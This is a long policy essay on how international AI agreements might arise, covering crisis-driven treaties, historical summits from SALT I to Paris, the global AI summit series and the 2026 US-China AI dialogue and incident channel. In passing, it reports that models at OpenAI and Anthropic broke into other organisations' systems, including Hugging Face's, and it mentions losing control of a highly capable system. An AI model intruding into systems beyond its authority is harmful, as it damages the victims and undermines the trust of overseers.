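Neither convention set rules for building or running a reactor. Governments adopted a treaty on that subject, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, only in June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996. It relied on national reports and review by other parties, with no compulsory inspections. Within five months, the worst accident in the history of nuclear power had produced a duty to warn, but general duties on plant safety took eight years. If AI followed the same pattern, a crisis would quickly produce an incident notification channel, while limits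 on development, which most advocates of a frontier AI treaty want, would come much later or not at all. The test ban of 1963 is a partial exception because it restricted conduct within a year of the Cuban crisis, but its negotiators had a draft and a rule whose observance they could check from abroad.

### Leicht's case against preventive agreement

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht reached a similar conclusion a year before the Chatham House paper. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, he argues that "meaningful" preventive governance is nearly impossible. He published the essay in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, on 31 March 2025, ten weeks into President Trump's second term.

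He thinks no design, however clever, would satisfy everyone, because the governments that matter do not want one. In his view, most proposals miss this by treating AI as a coordination problem. The United States needs little from other countries on AI. A proposal led by China would make Washington suspicious of any state that supported it, and those states depend on American chips and models. Both powers would have to expose closely guarded secrets to make a limit verifiable. Middle powers have little leverage, know less about AI than the governments they hope to restrain, and may look as if they are trying to catch up.

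Governments also disagree about how much AI matters. Leicht cites the Biden administration's plan to sort countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. He argues that a government that thought its security depended on those chips would have fought hard over its tier, yet India and the European Union put up little resistance. States that disagree this much about the stakes will not accept the same burdens.

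Even if governments agreed today, their views would change before they finished negotiating. The EU's AI Act began as technical consumer-protection law. When AI became politically prominent, ministers and heads of government took over from the officials who had done the early bargaining. These leaders had different priorities and little reason to honour the officials' compromises, and the law almost failed. A treaty takes longer to negotiate and involves more governments, so Leicht expects several such shocks along the way.

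He names four kinds of event that could align governments' interests for long enough to reach a narrow agreement:

- AI misuse that threatens states, such as a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen.
- The spread of very powerful AI to rogue actors.
- An arms race that becomes too expensive for the countries leading it, as naval building had before the Washington conference.
- Economic disruption and inequality that lead to mass migration.

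Leicht expects many small moments like these, each producing a rule on one subject. His model is the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. It dealt with one risk from one country. China and Russia supported it, and Iran mostly complied.

The Iran deal fits his argument imperfectly. It was a set of political commitments, not a treaty, which is one reason President Trump could abandon it so easily in 2018. It is also a poor example of rules written in a hurry, because negotiators needed about twenty months after an interim agreement in 2013, and diplomacy over the programme had begun a decade before that. Finally, six powers were pressing a weaker state to accept limits that they did not accept themselves. The deal may therefore be a reasonable guide to a US-Chinese agreement to keep dangerous models from terrorists, but it is a much weaker guide to how the two countries might limit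 each other.

Leicht also counts the deal as reactive, even though Iran had no bomb, because the dangers of nuclear weapons were already clear. His definition therefore allows a reactive agreement to come before the harm it is meant to prevent. This makes his position more moderate than his title, since he rules out only agreements made before leaders feel threatened.

### Drafting before the crisis

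Both arguments support writing the texts now. Leicht wants workable proposals "in the drawer", each narrow enough for leaders to adopt at a summit in the middle of the night. Each proposal should use the language of the policy field it affects, such as labour or security, and leaders should be able to adopt one part without the rest. He also wants more governments to understand AI before they need to, especially those that often mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar.

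Wilkinson and colleagues are more specific about the texts, arguing that states should agree in advance on a treaty's scope and purpose, its key obligations and definitions, and roughly how they would handle compliance. The rest should consist of modules that negotiators can match to the crisis, and existing bodies should do as much of the enforcement as possible. Governments could postpone the hardest arguments, over sovereignty and who pays, until they decide whether to bring the text into force. They could also agree on "red lines" that would trigger a procedure if crossed. For example, a threat involving AI-designed biological weapons could trigger a duty to report it.

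Their main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. A draft backed by the United States had existed for years before enough governments were ready to accept it. Kigali shows the value of a finished draft, but it also shows that governments can reach a binding agreement without a sudden disaster to prompt them.

The paper's other recommendations concern what governments can do in the first days of an emergency. National AI safety institutes should have a formal role in crisis response and send joint teams of experts across borders. Companies should build ways to shut down their systems and agree beforehand how they will share information with governments. Officials should set up back-channels, run simulation exercises, and prepare to investigate jointly so that they can agree on what caused an incident. Wilkinson and colleagues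 present all this as second best to an agreement reached before anyone is hurt.

Some of these drafts exist. By the summer of 2026 the newsletter Logogram had published *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which recommends a dedicated line because the existing military and diplomatic ones lack the speed and technical expertise. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose regular talks modelled on the two militaries' talks about encounters at sea. Both proposals suit Leicht's drawer, but they concern communication. A leader looking there for a tested way to verify a limit on training would find much less. Researchers can draft an inspection clause in a week, but developing the equipment and trust it depends on takes years.

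### How a crisis can make agreement harder

An AI crisis that frightens two governments may still make them less likely to agree. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* describes how a military crisis that starts with an AI failure could escalate. The damaged state retaliates, perhaps with its own AI-enabled weapons, and each further use is another chance for a system to fail or provoke the other side. A government that believes it nearly lost a war because its rival had better AI might well decide to develop AI faster. Frightened leaders will choose restraint only if they think limits on AI will protect them better than being ahead of their rival.

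Whether a crisis leads to agreement depends heavily on whom people blame. After Chernobyl, nobody could seriously dispute where the radiation had come from. An AI agent that attacks a power grid might be following a government's orders, a criminal's or nobody's, and the victim may not be able to tell which for weeks. COVID-19 showed that an argument over origins can replace cooperation. The conditions for a similar quarrel over AI already existed in the summer of 2026. Washington was accusing Chinese companies of copying American models, and ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites an article in Chinese state media that accused the United States of mixing up AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

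Rules made in haste can be bad. Leicht himself warns of the Treaty of Versailles, whose negotiators pushed experts aside to satisfy a public that wanted Germany punished. After the financial crisis, countries left out of the negotiations had to live with rules that others had written. Opponents of AI treaties also have reason to fear a crisis, because it weakens the vetoes that block enforceable limits. *AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports talks and crisis channels but opposes any enforceable limit because rivals could use it to catch up with the United States.

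The most serious objection is that the crisis could come too late to be useful. In earlier crises, regulators could recapitalise the banks and doctors could vaccinate people against the virus, but nobody can recall model weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. If people lost control of a system much more capable than they are, there might be no opportunity to negotiate afterwards. The strength of this objection depends on whether smaller accidents are likely to come first. If they are, reactive agreement could work, provided governments take them seriously. But people can also learn to live with repeated small accidents. Leicht already thought in 2025 that a "wake-up call" was becoming less likely as policymakers got used to AI progress.

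Governments sometimes agree to binding rules before a crisis, as they did when they banned blinding lasers and seabed nuclear weapons. But armed forces gave up little in those cases, so the bans do not show that governments could agree to such early rules on something as valuable as frontier AI.

### The dialogue and the incidents of 2026

The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI safety when President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The agreement followed a jump in AI capability rather than an AI disaster. A week before the meeting, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the security concerns around Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos, made it time to start talks. The two sides' views had also converged.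 The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that month that recognition of the most extreme risks was "no longer one-sided", and pointed to a Shanghai laboratory that had developed its own tests for them.

This counts in part against Leicht. He expected the United States to want nothing from other countries on AI except concessions on other subjects, and he expected governments' beliefs about AI to differ widely until something happened. Fourteen months later, the two most important governments had agreed to discuss AI. But he was right that any opening would be narrow and that political leaders rather than technical officials would drive it, and a dialogue is not the "meaningful" governance he called nearly impossible. His forecast would be wrong if the two countries accepted a verified limit on their own developers before AI had done serious damage. As of early December 2026, they had accepted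 no limits.

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were developing or testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. These incidents are a mild test of the Chatham House argument, because they caused much less damage than the three crises in the paper.

The incidents did change what diplomats talked about. On 23 September the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and the incidents were part of the background (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). At the meeting, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called for rapid reporting (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier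 AI*, 2026). Three days earlier, the United States had said it was proposing an incident notification channel to China (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). Before the summer, the two governments had announced hardly any content for their dialogue, but by late September they had a specific proposal to consider. The incidents probably helped, although others had been recommending such a channel anyway.

The two governments' positions on limits barely moved. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Washington to support international efforts to "pace" the development of automated AI research. On 8 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, replied to talk of a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which quotes him, nonetheless argues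 that the shock of the incidents created an opening. The Center, a left-leaning think tank, wanted talks on pacing, so it had reason to look for an opening. Its better evidence is that the Trump administration, which generally dislikes regulation, had quietly begun to control the release of the most advanced American models. That again suggests that alarm changes domestic policy first.

At the Security Council, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). In mid-November the two sides had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*,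 2026).

Wilkinson and colleagues' conditions partly explain this modest result. The harm was limited and fell unequally on the major powers. The models were American, so China could easily treat the problem as one of American companies. In a post that many observers read as a list of conditions for the talks, China's state broadcaster asked whether the United States should not first investigate its own companies and submit them to outside audits. It also asked for a distinction between genuine security threats and technological competition. There was also no AI counterpart to the IAEA, with guidelines ready for governments to turn into law.

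## What a leaders' summit can and cannot start

Unlike a crisis, a leaders' summit usually has a date that officials know months ahead, so they can prepare for it. PauseAI (2024), a group that campaigns to halt the training of the most powerful models, argues that an international agreement "is typically established through a summit" and wants a treaty to be the main goal of one. In the best-documented cases, though, leaders finished, rescued or redirected work that officials had begun years earlier.

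### The parts of a summit

Before a summit, officials negotiate to narrow their differences and draft most of what the leaders will sign. The Reagan Library's *Study on US Soviet Summits, 1972-79* (1985), written by State Department historians, covers six meetings, all of which followed extensive negotiations. The leaders themselves resolved only a few deadlocks on arms control. If this preparation fails, the leaders arrive with nothing to sign, or each side arrives prepared for a different meeting.

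A summit date forces ministries that could argue for another year to settle, because their leaders do not want to come home with nothing. But the deadline also leads to careless drafting and puts more pressure on whichever leader needs a success more.

Unlike their negotiators, leaders at a summit can overrule a ministry and trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another. Without expert help, leaders may concede something they do not understand, or link subjects so closely that a dispute over one prevents agreement on the rest.

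The leaders then issue a joint text, which may be a treaty, a declaration or a few sentences. It fails if its vague wording hides a disagreement, or if the people who wrote it had no authority to speak for everyone it concerns. Finally, the leaders hand a mandate back to officials, who have to turn the text into detailed rules. An agreement can lapse unnoticed at this stage, because ministries that lost the argument at the summit get another chance to resist, and sometimes nobody is assigned to continue the work.

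### SALT I and the date in May

American and Soviet delegations opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969 without a summit to launch them. President Nixon refused to meet the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, until there was enough progress to guarantee success. He changed his mind in 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia made him unpopular and he wanted a dramatic peace move to quiet the protests. The Soviet government stalled until the summer of 1971, when Nixon revealed that he would visit China. That August, the two sides scheduled the Moscow summit for 22 May 1972.

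They now had nine months to finish two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty would limit defences against missiles, and an Interim Agreement would freeze the number of missile launchers for five years. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, bargained privately with the Soviet ambassador while the official delegations met in Helsinki and Vienna. He did not tell the American delegation what he was discussing. When Nixon left for Moscow, the Interim Agreement still needed a great deal of work, while the ABM Treaty needed only minor work.

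The leaders handled the details badly. Brezhnev agreed that each country's two defensive sites should be 1,500 kilometres apart, unaware that the delegations in Helsinki had already settled on 1,300. Nixon and Kissinger proposed a limit on increases in missile size, and a military adviser in Helsinki noticed that it would stop the United States' own Minuteman III programme. Brezhnev seemed willing to accept strict limits on missiles and silos. The Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, then met, and at 1.15 the next morning his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, produced papers that withdrew the concessions. Kissinger later wrote that "heads of government should not negotiate complex subjects".

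Nixon's authority mattered more than his knowledge of missile silos. On 24 May the proposed limits on submarine missiles leaked, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, threatened to withdraw their support. Nixon decided to go ahead without it if necessary. Two days later the Soviet side accepted the American position on the remaining points but insisted on signing that evening. The delegations finished the text on their way to Moscow, and it contained errors, so Nixon and Brezhnev signed corrected copies in private the next day. The communiqué also had to be worked out. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kissinger asked Gromyko to change "great step" to "major step", and Gromyko replied that it made no difference in Russian.

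The deadline worked because both leaders wanted the agreement and most of it already existed. The historians had no access to White House records and relied partly on Kissinger's memoirs, so they may overstate his role. They also note that the rough negotiating process later helped opponents of better relations with Moscow attack the agreement.

At a summit in Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed in principle on equal totals of strategic weapons without settling which weapons counted. Officials then could not agree whether the totals included American cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber called the Backfire. Negotiators did not complete a treaty, SALT II, until June 1979, and the Senate never approved it. Two leaders could make the same mistake if they agreed on a ceiling for computing power that their officials measured differently.

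### Reykjavik and the INF Treaty

On 15 September 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wrote to President Reagan to suggest "a quick one-on-one meeting". They met in Reykjavik less than four weeks later. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) contains documents from both governments that show how differently the two sides had prepared. The Americans expected a preliminary talk that might, at best, split the difference between 5,500 and 6,400 ballistic missile warheads. Gorbachev had told his team that his ultimate aim was to eliminate nuclear weapons.

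Gorbachev offered to halve strategic arsenals, and over two days the leaders discussed abolishing them. The military experts who worked through the night between sessions could not keep up, and the American team kept bargaining from proposals made that January. The talks broke down over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence programme. Gorbachev made every other agreement conditional on confining tests of its space components to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. The leaders' power to trade across subjects worked against them, because one dispute blocked several nearly complete agreements.

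Officials then took back much of what Reagan had been willing to give. On 3 November Reagan signed *National Security Decision Directive 250*, which told the Joint Chiefs to plan for a world without ballistic missiles, largely within existing budgets, but left out his willingness to abolish all nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs promptly replied that giving up the missiles would require large increases in spending on conventional forces, and according to Savranskaya and Blanton no realistic planning followed. By 30 October Gorbachev had moved close to Reagan's position on SDI, but the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, was about to weaken the president.

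The part of the bargain that survived covered intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), the missiles that threatened Europe and Asia. Negotiators had been discussing them on and off since 1980. At Reykjavik the leaders agreed that each side could keep 100 warheads on such missiles, none of them in Europe, and the Soviets accepted on-site inspection in principle, according to a US Department of Defense chronology. On 28 February 1987 the Soviet government announced that it would sign an INF agreement without waiting for a deal on SDI. Four days later the United States presented a draft treaty based on the Reykjavik terms.

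Ministers and officials still took nine months to finish the treaty. In April Gorbachev proposed eliminating shorter-range missiles as well. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, could not respond to him because his instructions did not cover the proposal, and the NATO allies endorsed it only in June. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

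The Reykjavik summit was only one reason for the INF Treaty. In documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to separate the missiles from SDI mainly because Reagan was politically weak and had two years left. Fear of bad publicity in Europe over new Soviet nuclear tests also contributed. But both governments had learned at the summit roughly what an INF agreement would contain, so they had something to sign once Gorbachev stopped tying the missiles to SDI.

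### Copenhagen and Paris

Leaders attended the end of the 2009 UN climate conference and the start of the 2015 one. In 2009, more than a hundred heads of state or government came to Copenhagen for the close of a two-week conference that was supposed to settle what would follow the Kyoto Protocol's first set of emission targets. Officials had made so little progress beforehand that a full legal agreement was already unrealistic, according to *The Copenhagen Climate Change Accord* (Bodansky, 2010). Delegations also quarrelled over whether to negotiate in small groups and over texts that the Danish hosts wanted to introduce (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009*, 2009).

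About twenty-five leaders, ministers and other heads of delegation then wrote an agreement themselves. In an analysis, the environmental news site Grist (2009) called this virtually unprecedented and noted that the talks had been "hopelessly deadlocked" three days earlier. Their agreement, the Copenhagen Accord, set a goal of limiting warming to 2°C, let each country choose its own target or actions, and promised poorer countries money. It was a political text, and the full conference would not adopt it, only "took note" of it. Sudan, Venezuela, Bolivia and Nicaragua led the objections, arguing that a small group had bypassed the formal meetings.

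About 150 leaders attended the opening day of the Paris climate conference, 30 November 2015, gave speeches and left. More than 180 countries had already submitted their pledges, and Barack Obama and Xi Jinping had announced theirs together a year earlier. The leaders' job was to tell their delegations in public that they wanted an agreement. Ministers and officials finished it on 12 December. The Americans found a "shall" in the final text that might have obliged the president to seek the Senate's approval, and the organisers changed it to "should" as a technical correction. The Paris Agreement entered into force in less than a year.

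Copenhagen and Paris differed in more than the timing of leaders' involvement, so comparing them doesn't show that leaders should open negotiations but never close them. The Paris negotiators had a mandate from 2011, a prior understanding between the two largest emitters, and a model in which countries set their own targets, much of it inherited from Copenhagen. Bodansky had doubted that mid-level negotiators would soon achieve more than leaders could, and thought the Copenhagen Accord might be the most climate diplomacy would produce for some time, but countries agreed on a treaty less than six years later. Although the leaders at Copenhagen couldn't make up for missing preparation, they settled part of what negotiators used to prepare for Paris.

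### The AI summits

Governments have held four global AI summits since 2023, and none has been part of a treaty negotiation. At Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023, the signatories of the declaration agreed to identify shared risks, build scientific understanding of them and develop their own national policies. They did not agree on common rules or on who should write them. The United States announced its own safety institute at the summit, as *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (2023) recounts.

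The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to giving officials a specific task. Governments agreed to work on thresholds, meaning the levels of risk from a model that would call for a response. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the summit series as a natural place to settle them. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), China declined to sign the Seoul Declaration, though it had signed the one at Bletchley. Companies made firmer promises in Seoul than governments did, and the companies' safety frameworks were due by the next summit.

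The Paris summit in February 2025 dropped the emphasis on danger. Its statement called for safe, open and inclusive AI and contained no thresholds. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counts 61 signatories. China signed, but the United States and Britain refused. In his speech, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A more substantial text might have satisfied Britain but would have been even harder for the United States to accept.

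The declaration signed at the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi in February lists 87 states, including the United States, China, Britain and Russia, together with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not mention frontier AI. The signatories mostly "take note of" platforms and guidelines that others may use. Officials had settled much of the wording before the summit opened; a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), went to European officials on 10 February. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) infers from the American signature that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures.

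The summit series has not become a treaty negotiation mainly because no group of governments has given it a mandate to negotiate one. Each host chooses the guests and largely sets the agenda, so it can abandon the previous summit's unfinished work. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) identified this problem before the Paris summit. It credited the series with useful results, including an international scientific report on AI safety, but found that the series depended heavily on hosts who could organise quickly and already knew the subject. It proposed that the previous, current and next hosts plan together with the help of a small permanent staff. It also proposed two tracks, with a core group of leading AI countries discussing advanced AI and a wider group discussing its benefits. A July update (Velasco, Schuler et al., 2026) found that the series still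 had informal rules, agendas driven by the host and an improvised secretariat.

Size is another obstacle. Delegates from more than 100 countries came to Delhi, including over 20 heads of state, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) puts total attendance at 600,000 and reports criticism that companies dominated while civil society was physically excluded. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) called a global treaty "a distant dream" and recommended developing solutions in smaller expert or regional meetings, then bringing them to the large ones. Smaller meetings would fix the preparation, but they would not make the United States or China want limits. Neither would a core group, since both countries would have to belong to it.

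Geneva will host the next summit in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates the one after. Announcing the Geneva meeting, Swiss president Guy Parmelin said it would focus on international law and commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The government's plan six months later was more cautious. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names two priorities, prosperity for all and the trustworthy use of AI, and aims for "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches", but does not mention a treaty. The Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the work. Several governments could still use the Geneva summit to announce a negotiating mandate if they agreed on one beforehand.

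### One sentence on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the two countries' leaders had jointly accepted a limit on a use of AI. Each government published the point in its own account of the meeting, but they signed no treaty, did not define control and agreed on no way to check compliance.

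The subject suited a meeting of two leaders. Both had final authority over their country's nuclear forces, so they did not need the consent of a legislature or a company, and neither was giving up something he wanted. The meeting also followed some preparation. Biden and Xi had agreed in California a year earlier that their governments would discuss AI, officials had met in Geneva in May 2024, and scholars and former officials had been talking unofficially for longer. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes the institution's dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing as a place to explore subjects before governments have settled their positions. It is hard to measure how much such talks contributed to the sentence in Lima.

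The sentence doesn't settle how far the decision can depend on AI. A president who has six minutes to decide, and relies on an AI system to judge whether an attack is under way, is still formally in control. Officials would have needed a mandate to work out which warning and planning systems the principle covers. The two leaders did not announce one, and Biden left office nine weeks later.

### Whether only leaders can begin

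Sceptics can cite all of these cases. The AI summits produced publicity but little follow-up by governments, and SALT I shows how tired leaders working to a deadline make mistakes. Dependence on two leaders is probably the most serious weakness. Iran-Contra damaged Reagan within weeks of Reykjavik, and Gorbachev hoped to sign a treaty on strategic weapons before Reagan left office but did not. Both leaders also had unusual personal convictions about abolishing nuclear weapons, which their successors might not have shared.

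Officials began both the SALT and the INF negotiations without a summit, so supporters of summits are wrong if they mean literally that only leaders can start talks on something as important as frontier AI. A better argument for summits is that only leaders can order their own governments to give up a position. Gorbachev included a new missile, the SS-23, in the INF Treaty despite heavy criticism from his military. Reagan overruled his defence secretary, who wanted to keep some of the missiles with non-nuclear warheads. On AI, a negotiator from one ministry could hardly offer to relax chip export controls in return for limits on training, because other ministries would have to agree to both.

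Leaders can also start a dialogue, as Trump and Xi did in May 2026. But a dialogue permits officials to talk, whereas SALT's negotiators had instructions to produce a text. No draft on frontier AI exists that two leaders could finish in a week, even with a firm summit date.

Nixon's original rule, to hold a summit only when success was assured, would guard against most of these failures, but it would also have ruled out the Reykjavik summit. A risky summit can be worth holding if officials record each point the leaders agree on and keep those points separate, so that a later government can take up one without reopening the whole bargain.

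## The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026 as a test of summit diplomacy

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. The leaders had ample chances to talk, but by early December their meetings had produced no limit on the development of frontier AI. The meetings had produced a government dialogue on AI, an agreement to set up an incident notification channel, and an understanding about human involvement in military decisions.

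### A dialogue without an agenda

AI was a minor subject of Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Neither government explicitly mentioned their technology rivalry in its official summary of the talks, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Four days after Trump left, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed, in answer to a question at a press briefing, that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. He gave no date, agenda or lead ministry in the remarks carried by Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations briefing *Making Sense of the Trump Xi Summit* judged the visit as a whole more symbolic than substantive.

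Over the summer, specialists suggested what the dialogue should cover. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended that the two countries exchange technical practices, without bargaining, and only on shared problems such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. They would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. They also wanted each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts, because the 2024 Geneva meeting had stalled over mismatched political and technical counterparts.

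A Chinese scholar quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* took much the same position. She called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred technical exchanges on safety testing, scenario exercises, discussion of terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents. She worried, among other things, that a government might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Experts in both countries had thus agreed on a short list of things to try, which did not include a limit on developers, before the two governments had discussed any details.

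### Two companies slow down

In September, two leading American developers said they were slowing their own work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk". Sam Altman scaled back development at OpenAI and wrote that competitive pressure did not justify recklessness. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports both statements and suggests that such remarks helped create the conditions for the Washington summit.

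The announcements weakened the companies' usual argument that nobody can leave the race. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again. But a company that slows down voluntarily is free to speed up again, and neither company can offer China anything on behalf of the American government. President Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests in 1963 was a better opening move because he spoke for a state and made his restraint depend on what other states did. A voluntary slowdown may even reduce China's reason to bargain, because China benefits from it without giving anything up. On the other hand, Washington might find it easier to accept a limit that its leading companies already observed.

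Trump played down the need to slow AI development, telling reporters in Ireland that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Roytburg also lists Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, among the industry figures who did not back Amodei and Altman. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, told the Security Council that he worried less about powerful AI than about a few companies and countries controlling it. He based this on an incident that summer, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. His staff tried to defend the systems with closed American models, but were blocked by the models' safeguards and used an open Chinese model instead.

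Roytburg points out that a few rich companies could most easily meet the requirements Amodei and Altman favour, such as extensive testing and a coordinated pace. Their support for such rules is therefore weaker evidence of alarm than if the rules threatened their position. The slowdowns are better evidence, to the extent that they hurt the companies.

### New York, 20 September

The talks that gave the dialogue some content took place at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan, where US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and trade representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a communication channel, not as anything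 like a treaty. Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded.

China did not respond publicly to the proposal at first. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) devotes one short sentence to AI, after three paragraphs on trade. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that on 24 September the commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Officials from the two countries had discussed AI outside that mechanism two years earlier, in Geneva.

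Putting the Treasury in charge gave the AI talks senior negotiators and a calendar without the need for a new forum, because Bessent and He were already in their eighth round of trade talks. But trade officials do not test models or command armed forces, the kind of mismatch MacCarthy and Schonander had warned about. The arrangement also makes the AI talks depend on the trade relationship. If the tariff truce collapsed, Bessent and He would have to keep discussing AI while their governments fought over trade.

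Bessent's proposal also needs a threshold for when a government should use the line. The phrase "national security event" leaves each government to judge its own systems, and a government has a reason to stay silent because a warning might reveal to a rival where a system is weak. A neighbouring state can detect radiation after a nuclear accident, but the other side may never learn that there was an AI event to report. Neither government can therefore tell whether the other uses the line when it should, although it can tell whether the other answers.

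### "Leave it exactly where it is"

Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day Amodei told the Security Council that no leader, company or nation could manage the technology alone, and asked governments to start with small agreements. Pakistan's foreign minister called for human judgment and control over AI but added that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this remark as a criticism of American chip controls. Pakistan had helped found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a 29-country body that China launched in July.

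On the morning of 24 September, before receiving Xi at the White House, Trump posted that "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI in general, would be a big topic of their talks, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (Department of Justice). Hours later Xi, standing beside him, said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control".

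The gap Roytburg sees between Trump's public statements and his officials' private talks was real, but narrower than it looks. The talks concerned warnings, and a duty to warn does not restrict what developers build, so Trump could accept the channel and still say that he had left AI as it was. Xi's words also committed China to little. He asked for human control without saying who would have to do what to secure it, and a government can endorse that principle while opposing every rule that might enforce it.

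The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, sets out its terms on AI:

- a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November
- a bilateral communication channel for incidents
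- the use of "super intelligence" by both sides as the name for AI

Chinese state television published China's list of outcomes as *中美达成八点成果共识* ("China and the United States reach eight points of consensus") (央视新闻, 2026). The seventh point covers the dialogue, the November meeting and the channel, and the eighth covers a pair of pandas for the Atlanta zoo. The Chinese text uses the ordinary word for artificial intelligence throughout, although according to the American statement both sides had agreed to use the new term.

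The disagreement over a name does no harm while the governments are only promising to talk, but it would matter if they tried to set limits, because most researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems that may not exist yet. If the two leaders announced a limit on "SI", their officials could be left to argue over what it covered, as happened after Vladivostok.

Neither account explains which incidents would require a warning or what the warning should contain. The two armed forces also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications. Wu (2026) concluded in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, and called the one-page Chinese statement "light on details".

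### From the November speech to Shenzhen

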